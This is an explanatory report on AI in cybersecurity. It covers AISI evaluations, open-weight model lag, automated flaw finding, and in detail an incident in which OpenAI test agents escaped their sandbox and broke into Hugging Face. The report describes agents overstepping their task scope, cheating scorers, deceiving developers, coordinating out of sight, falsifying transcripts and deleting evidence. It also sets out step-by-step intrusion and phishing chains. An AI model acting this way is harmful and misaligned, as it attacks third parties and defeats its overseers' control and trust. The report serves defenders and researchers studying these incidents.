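The ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a test of what a model does when its instructions do not call for a particular attack. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave it security tasks in a simulated environment that included fake internet sites, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

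The model used methods familiar from human attacks on open-source projects. It invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to such projects. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

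Unclear instructions explain part of the rate. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. The main uncertainty is whether the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents. AISI had already disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

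The finding also affects how to read other test results, because a model that will break rules to reach its goal may solve a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked for cheating cheated at least some of the time in cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

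OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so the 29.2% figure does not apply to the public product. It is more relevant to models whose safeguards users can remove.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at cyber tasks. It took the two strongest open-weight candidates, found the closed model that performed about as well as each, and counted the months between their releases. The models attempted 70 short tasks, five times each, and a test called The Last Ones.

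| | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable closed model on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on short tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Cost per solved task, open against closed | $6.12 against $15.17 | $0.28 against $12.50 |
| Cost of a full run on The Last Ones, open against closed | $46 against $85 | $1.19 against $85 |

On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than its score on short tasks suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best model of its time, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the range is longer than seven months. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it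 has only a few ranges.

An attacker who runs one of these models escapes the provider's controls and can train the refusals away. AISI's testers did not need to, because they got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. An attacker could also run the model about 70 times on The Last Ones for the price of one run with Claude Opus 4.5. But more runs only help with steps that a model sometimes gets right, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will usually stop at the same place.

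Mathur quotes AISI on the barriers between a test result and a real attack: an attacker has to get around the provider's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the victim's security team. Open weights remove only the first barrier, which makes the victim's defences more important.

Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to AFP, so AISI's wider range of four to seven months would put them between January and April 2027. The lag may change. AISI measured it by comparing open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances, and says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those advances. AISI and its US counterpart found in a joint assessment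 that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, still trailed the leading American closed models.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, the guardrails of American models hindered its analysis of the attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

### Finding and repairing flaws automatically

The largest public contest for AI defenders was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Each team's system searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted, and wrote repairs without human help.

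Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

The totals of 54 flaws found and 43 repaired combine the results of seven competing systems, so a project that used only one of them should expect less. The systems repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found, which suggests that both finding and repairing flaws were significant obstacles. The models in these systems are also well over a year old, and DARPA has not repeated the final with newer ones. Because the flaws were planted, the organisers could count how many the systems missed, which is impossible when nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. But a flaw planted for a contest may be easier to recognise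 than one that has survived years of review.

Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's DeepMind laboratory and its security team Project Zero, searches software for unknown flaws. It gives a language model tools like those of a human researcher: a code browser, a place to run small test programs, and a debugger, which shows what a program does as it runs. One method is to show the model a recent fix and ask whether the same mistake exists elsewhere in the code.

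In November 2024 Google announced that its AI system Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, an open-source database used in a very large number of phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google reported another SQLite flaw, which it believed attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. The next month it listed 20 more flaws in open-source software. Google says the AI found and reproduced each one by itself, and that a human expert checked each report before it was sent. These cases show that an AI system can find serious flaws that people had missed. Google has not published how much code it searched or how many false leads it discarded, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

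In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an alliance with rival laboratories and other companies for security testing, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic said at the time that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, which gives defenders access to its cyber models and other tools. In August it added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, for defenders it has vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Frontier models had been refusing requests from many defenders. A request to find a way into a program looks much the same from the program's maintainer as from an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker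 will often stop the maintainer too.

### From a find to a fix

A flaw that an AI system finds does not make anyone safer until users run corrected software. Suppose a model finds a mistake in an open-source library that an AI gateway uses to read web requests. The following has to happen:

1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real, usually by producing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
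2. The finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the library.
3. The maintainers judge how serious it is, write or review a repair, and check that the repair does not break anything else.
4. They release a new version and publish an advisory.
5. The gateway's developers adopt the new library and release their own update.
6. The organisations that run the gateway install it.

The process can stall at step 1 because models produce plausible reports about flaws that do not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, an open-source program for transferring data over networks, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described genuine vulnerabilities. He blamed AI-written submissions for part of the volume. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. A system that must reproduce a flaw before reporting it, as Big Sleep does,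 shifts the work of checking that the flaw is real from the maintainer to the finder.

Accurate reports create a different problem, because many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers and a model can find flaws faster than they can fix them. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it said that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Many of the reports were recent, so the figure measures the backlog at its peak rather than how many flaws will stay open. AI-written repairs could shrink the backlog, but a maintainer still has to read them. Accepting repairs without review would give supply-chain attackers another way in, since they may submit changes that look helpful, as GPT-6 Astra did in the simulation.

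The software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026)) describes how OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment before the Hugging Face intrusion. The agent used a zero-day, a flaw not yet repaired, in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. Artifactory's maker, JFrog, released an update whose notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. The agent had found at least one of these, the zero-day it used to escape.

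The maintainers cannot control steps 5 and 6. Unlike the operator of an online service, they cannot update other people's copies and usually do not know who runs the old version.

### Which side gains

People who expect AI to favour defenders argue that publishing code lets its maintainers, and anyone else who cares about its safety, search it for flaws before attackers do. Maintainers can run a model on every proposed change and stop a flaw before release. Each repair also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to find a new way in. On this view, a program has a limited number of flaws, and cheap AI searches will eventually let defenders fix most of those that a model can find.

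The opposing argument starts from the imbalance that defenders must close every serious flaw while an attacker needs one. Suppose a program has *N* serious flaws, an attacker's model finds each with probability *a*, and defenders repair each beforehand with probability *r*. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *r*))ᴺ

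If a system has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each, the attacker succeeds 88% of the time when defenders repair nothing. If defenders repair 61%, the share repaired in DARPA's final, the attacker still succeeds 55% of the time. Repairing 90% would lower that to about 18%.

Attackers and defenders probably don't search independently, though, which could help defenders. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the flaws defenders miss will be hard for attackers to find too. Google's second SQLite case fits this, since Big Sleep found a flaw that attackers apparently had as well. But GPT-6 Astra found zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, which suggests that a stronger model may find flaws in code where a weaker one found none. Much then depends on who gets the stronger model first. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders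 with access to the best closed systems to prepare, and refusals or slow vetting use up part of that time.

Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it into memory, the old version presumably did not. Defenders can also learn from patches, as Big Sleep does when it looks for similar mistakes elsewhere.

*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the open-source engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, GPT-6 Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while using far less text. It also found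 and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws), which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. These are OpenAI's own results, and they do not show how quickly a model can turn a newly published patch into a working attack.

That speed determines how long users have to update. Suppose an attacker needs one day to turn a patch into an attack, and an organisation installs updates once a week. If patches appear at random times, the organisation is exposed for an average of just over two and a half days per patch. If it installs every update within a day, it is never exposed to attacks built this way. NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, is based on the same reasoning, although many organisations need longer to test updates.

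Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from the July intrusion. Its team wrote that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but that the agent could test more paths and replace failed ones faster, which makes ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders.

The evidence somewhat supports the optimistic view for actively maintained projects whose developers have access to strong models. Their code is likely to contain fewer easy flaws after each search. Organisations that update slowly are worse off, because faster discovery leads to more published repairs, and attackers can learn from each one about a flaw that those organisations still have. To settle the wider dispute, researchers would need to measure how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and compare the time from patch to attack with the time users take to install the patch.

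## Real attacks carried out by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's live systems, which had a security team and customers, unlike AISI's simulated networks. The agents had escaped their test environment through flaws in a package server that OpenAI ran for them, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent system, but the company could not say whose system it was or which model it used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Longer accounts followed from Hugging Face (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026), OpenAI (a technical report) and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Two METR staff members and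 a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI.

### How the agents came to work together

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag, a string that proves it succeeded. The company ran the models without its usual cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

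The test launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another in folder names on the package server. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that one agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

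Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would check each transcript and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the flags would have counted. METR concludes that the agents broke into a company mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

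### From a data set to a server's credentials

The agents first needed a machine outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. The next day one agent found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public data set. It posted the tokens on the message board after confirming that they could be used to upload files. Scanners such as GitGuardian's look for leaked tokens like these.

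Hugging Face automatically reads uploaded data sets so that visitors can see the first few rows. The programs that do this, called workers, open files written by strangers. According to OpenAI, the attack on 11 July went as follows (all times are UTC).

1. At 04:35 an agent uploaded a data set in HDF5, a format for scientific data in which one file can refer to data stored in another. The reference pointed to the environment variables of whichever program opened the file.
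2. At 04:38 an agent requested the first rows. A worker opened the file, followed the reference and returned its own environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.
3. At 05:04 an agent posted Hugging Face and cloud credentials on the message board, where agents with other tasks could use them.
4. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a worker through a second flaw. Hugging Face's software evaluated expressions in a data set's description, so an attacker could hide a command in one.
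5. An agent then used this flaw to install a script that fetched new orders every five seconds from a public Hugging Face data set and uploaded the results there. In all, the agents ran code on 41 workers.

The agents did not need to run code on Hugging Face's machines in steps 1 to 3. A scanner that looked only for programs hidden in uploaded files, as in the pickle attacks, would probably not have flagged the HDF5 file.

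### One credential for several clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes containers across a cluster of machines. Each program in a cluster can have a service account, an identity with its own permissions. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a secondary analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, describes how the agents moved between these identities. From a worker, an agent obtained tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, the program that connects disks to containers. The driver's permissions allowed it to create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agent created one with access to the files of the machine it ran on, which gave the agent control of that machine.

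From there it could read the cluster's stored secrets. One record held 136 keys, including a key to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which connects machines to its internal network, and the credential of a connector that manages access to the clusters. Several clusters shared this credential, which belonged to the group with the highest administrator rights in Kubernetes. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agent had administrator control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters.

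Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) describes this chain as a short sequence of credential reads, none of which required the agents to defeat an authentication control. Delinea sells identity security, and its description leaves out the two programming flaws that let the agents in. The description does fit what happened after they got in, when the clusters accepted the connector's credential because it was valid, just as a mail server accepts a stolen bearer token.

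Shorter token lifetimes would have helped little. The storage driver's tokens lasted 24 hours, far longer than the one hour the NIST draft recommends, but an agent that shares a credential within half an hour of reading it would do so before even a one-hour token expired. Giving each cluster its own connector credential, with only the rights the connector needed, would have helped more, because stealing one would not have given access to another cluster.

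Other stolen credentials gave the agents further access:

| Stolen credential | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|
| VPN key | Connected the container at Modal to Hugging Face's internal network, which got them past the network restrictions on its source code |
| Signing key for a storage service | Forged an access token and downloaded a private 731 MB file for CyberGym, a related benchmark, from a user's account |
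| Key for the code repositories | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to a private one |
| Tokens for the company's internal chat | Searched messages for information about their evaluation |
| Database and cloud credentials | Read limited database results and data from Hugging Face's cloud storage |

The storage service accepted the forged token, as expected from the analysis of signing keys. The agents' proposed code change was potentially the most serious step for Hugging Face's users. It set off an automated build, which ran a small program that contacted an outside address. The change was never released, and someone closed the proposal and deleted the branch.

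Hugging Face says that it found no tampering with public models, data sets or hosted applications, and that its container images and published packages were clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later statement that the agents accessed customer content in only five data sets, all apparently connected with the two benchmarks. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries.

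### Detection and containment

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts and pick out the real ones. The company says this system exposed the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face dates the discovery only to the week of 13 July, after the weekend when the agents did most of their work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recorded actions for Saturday 11 July, 44% of the total. Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response.

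The company fixed both flaws, rebuilt the machines that the agents had controlled and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on which containers may start, and reported the incident to the police.

These steps may not have been the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, and Hugging Face's records end that day. METR's data do not show how long the agents would have continued undetected.

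OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. They took it offline and replaced it, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later. The staff who handled the June alert had seen agents using the server as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know this.

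On 19 July another alert, about activity on OpenAI's own systems, finally led to a full investigation. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and from this match both companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI had earlier contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI as a customer. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model.

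### A signing key that outlived the first attack

The agents also forged tokens inside OpenAI. On 26 June, one of them sent the package server a valid refresh token together with a fake administrator token whose signature was invalid. The server should have rejected the fake, but it signed the false contents without checking where they came from and returned a new administrator token with a valid signature. The cause was a programming mistake in the token exchange rather than a flaw in the cryptography.

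On 13 July, agents ran their own code on the replacement server, copied its signing key and used it to forge an administrator token. Six days later, agents in a different test found the encrypted key, the material to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens, all in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. They created a new administrator token, and the server accepted it.

Revoking the first forged token could not have ended this access, and replacing the key every 90 days would probably have been too slow. The server needed a new key as soon as the old one leaked, but nobody had noticed the leak yet.

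The agents then moved from the server to OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI reports that this later activity did not contribute to the intrusion into Hugging Face.

### AI in the forensic work

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never went to an outside provider.

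Hugging Face gives no error rate for this analysis. METR also had a lot to analyze, about 1,300 very long transcripts, and says it had to leave much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents". Some of the agents that produced the transcripts had found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

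An outside group, Swarm traces, checked the companies' accounts in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September. It reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' programs, which the agents had stored in public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched its own findings. The links included Hugging Face API keys and had been public for over two months, so anyone who found them in July could have used the keys until the company revoked them. The programs also contained attempts to delete evidence, which neither company had described publicly in detail.

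### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's replay of its timeline counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, usually rounded to 17,600. OpenAI dates the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. These dates can both be right because Hugging Face's count includes activity on the outside machine. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the company reconstructed the actions from its own logs and from logs recovered there. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 actions (28%) came before 11 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face. The total therefore shows how persistent the agents were, but it is a poor measure of the damage they did.

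OpenAI says the credentials taken included some for Hugging Face's "production database" and that the agents retrieved some database results. Those credentials could have let the agents read everything in the database, but Hugging Face reports a narrower loss of five data sets and the metadata of search queries. Only the database's own records can show what the agents read. Hugging Face has those records, so its account is the better guide to what customers lost, as long as its logs were complete.

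The two companies also differ on how much control the agents had over the clusters. Hugging Face reports administrator control of two. OpenAI reports administrator rights in one, which the agents used only to list the cluster's contents, and a highly privileged container in another. The accounts may differ because one describes what the credential permitted and the other describes what the agents did with it.

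Hugging Face revised its own account as well. In its first disclosure, it blamed the template flaw and a data-loading feature that runs code from the data set. According to the security company Elastic, the later timeline replaced the data-loading feature with the HDF5 file that leaked credentials. An administrator who disabled code in uploaded data sets because of the first report would not have blocked the attack through the HDF5 file.

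The accounts differ most on motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI at first described an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions, while METR, which had read the agents' reasoning, saw an attempt to understand the scorer. Either motive would lead agents to the same data sets, but the motive affects how a company could prevent a repeat. Hiding the answers better might help if the agents wanted answers, but if they were trying to satisfy a scorer on impossible tasks, the company would have to remove such tasks or train models to report that they cannot solve them.

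### Other agents that acted unasked

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the production systems of three organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

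In a misconfigured test, an agent told to attack a target can follow its instructions and still harm a third party if the test points it at the wrong machine or leaves a connection open. Fixing this is mostly ordinary engineering. By contrast, METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though their reasoning recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. Correct settings would have removed the opportunity without changing the agents' willingness to act outside their task.

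AISI has disclosed similar behaviour in its own testing. Across 122 runs of a cyber test, its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions and put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project. At most 16% of the runs were affected, since some may have produced several of these actions. This is one of the few cases where the number of attempts is known, but the agents had been set up to carry out cyber tasks, so the rate would be a poor estimate for an office assistant.

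Responsibility is harder to settle when no person chose the victim. Schneier, a writer on computer security, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A court convicted its author, Robert Morris, under that law. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company had the state of mind the law requires, or find another basis for liability.

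### Agents directed by criminals and states

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes attacks by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes, with high confidence, is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic said the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators told the model that they worked for a security firm carrying out legitimate tests, and split the work into small requests that each looked harmless.

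Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including searching for flaws, writing attack code and collecting credentials. People chose the targets and stepped in at four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network. No person approved that step at Hugging Face. The model's mistakes also slowed the operators, who had to check its results because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work.

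Two cases from 2026 involve open-source software more directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes an attack on 29 May in which a language model broke into a server running marimo, an open-source tool for writing and running Python code. The model escaped from its container and reached Kubernetes credentials, much as OpenAI's agents did six weeks later. Clark works for Sysdig, which sells protection for containers.

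The fourth campaign used AI for something less technical. It reached more than 340 organisations that use Microsoft 365, according to the security company Huntress, by abusing device-code sign-in, which exists for devices such as televisions that are awkward to type on. The theft works like this:

1. The attacker's program asks Microsoft for permission to sign in as a new device and receives a short code.
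2. The attacker sends the code to an employee with a plausible reason to enter it, such as a document to sign.
3. The employee types the code into Microsoft's real sign-in page and completes the usual checks, including any second factor.
4. Microsoft issues an access token and a refresh token to the device that requested the code, which belongs to the attacker.

AI mostly helps attackers increase the volume of their attacks. It can write a different message for each recipient, which makes the messages harder for filters to recognise, and it can help run many sign-ins at once. The employee sees a genuine web address, so the usual advice to check the address does not help.

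Proof of possession would not stop this theft either, because the attacker's program requests the token and the identity provider would tie the token to that program's key. The attacker can then use the refresh token to keep access until somebody revokes it, and a password change alone may not do that. An organisation can prevent the attack by turning off device-code sign-in for staff who do not need it, or by issuing tokens only to registered devices.

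In these campaigns a person wanted the stolen data and could sell or reuse it. OpenAI's agents had no use for Hugging Face's keys after their test ended, which probably limited the harm. A victim cannot count on this during an attack. On 16 July Hugging Face still thought the attacker might be a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, and it had to replace every exposed credential in either case.

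### What reports by the parties can prove

It is well established that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, because the two companies' separate records agree. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files, and the programs in the public links matched those in Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI's account is also convincing because it had little to gain from revealing such damaging facts as that staff had let a test continue after an alert in June, or that its agents had reached its security credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that Hugging Face could give only the victim's view until OpenAI identified the attacker.

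A company's statement that it found no sign of tampering is weaker evidence because it depends on the company's logs, and these agents tried to delete traces and worked from many machines. Hugging Face strengthened its denial by checking its published packages and container images directly. OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but this is a prediction about a situation that did not occur.

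METR's investigation provides a partly independent account. OpenAI decided what non-public information METR could publish, although METR says it redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 worth for the analysis. It did not check OpenAI's report or examine how the company had investigated the incident. METR also acknowledges that, while editing, it considered that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

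No comparable check exists for GTG-1002. Anthropic could see what the operators asked its model to do, but it published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that would let other security teams look for the group in their own logs. It also corrected the attack speed in its first announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work depends on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as work.

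These reports cannot show how common such attacks are. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. Without such logs, outsiders learn of an incident when a victim notices it or a company chooses to announce it.

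## Token thefts through open-source AI tools

OpenAI's agents stole credentials from one company at a time, but an attacker who poisons a popular software package can collect them from every machine that installs it. Attackers did this twice in 2026 with LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway. Both times, they gained access to the package with stolen credentials and then used it to steal many more.

LiteLLM had more than 95 million monthly downloads in March, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Other AI tools, such as agent frameworks and MCP servers, install it automatically, so many people have it without having chosen it.

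### March: an attack through a security scanner

The March attack started with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy as a safety check on its own code.

1. Attackers stole a personal access token from the Trivy project. On 19 March they used aqua-bot, a service account there, to publish a poisoned version, 0.69.4, as BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes. They also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made Trivy step for GitHub's build service.
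2. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying an exact version, so it fetched the poisoned one.
3. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, where it could read the fixed credentials that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI and two container registries. The attackers obtained copies.
4. On 24 March, from 10:39 UTC, they uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. They didn't touch the main code on GitHub, so nobody reviewing it there would have found anything wrong.
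5. The two versions searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets, and sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's own.

Steps 2 and 3 come from *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer. They had reason to stress the scanner's part in the attack, but they also list their own mistakes: the shared environment, the fixed credentials and the unspecified version. A post on DEV Community (2026), a site where programmers publish their own articles, adds that Aqua had replaced some of its credentials but missed others, which left the attackers a way in.

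Specifying a version would not have protected everyone, because a project can move a version tag to different code. A build that specified a trivy-action tag could still receive the malicious code. A build avoids this risk only if it identifies the code by its hash, which changes whenever the code does. Dholakia and Jaff have since adopted this method for LiteLLM's GitHub builds.

Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also installed a startup file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program used LiteLLM. A mistake in this file helped expose the attack. The malicious code started a second copy of Python, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. A developer named McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and published his findings, according to Snyk's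 *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

PyPI then quarantined the package, which blocks further downloads. The package had been available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and about 45 according to a responder's account, HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Snyk gives a quarantine time of about 13:38 UTC, which would mean about three hours. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected, a window that covers all three estimates.

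Researchers attribute the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacked several open-source projects that month. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

### Counting the victims

A repost on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives 46,996 direct downloads of the March versions in 46 minutes. The number of victims may differ, because one build server may download the same package dozens of times a day and security companies download copies to study them. A single download can also end up in a container image that runs on hundreds of machines.

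In August, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, reported close to 2,500 exposed organisations. Both companies seem to have studied the same stolen data, so their figures are probably not independent.

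A company's domain can appear in such an archive because its own server leaked a password, or because a supplier's laptop held a login for one of the company's websites. In the second case, the company itself may not have installed the compromised tool. The archive may also omit data that the thieves kept elsewhere. About 2,500 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many organisations have data in the archive, but the number that attackers later entered could be far smaller.

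Much larger figures describe potential reach. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, estimates that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, but nearly all of these would have been running an older version during those 40 minutes. The estimate also relies on Wiz's own data, which may not represent cloud users in general.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM published its releases from a private repository and through PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which a build obtains a short-lived credential for each release instead of storing a permanent one. The company also signed its container images. An engineer could start a release, but it had to be approved from a special account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

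The October attack got past all of this. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's final account, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the times in UTC.

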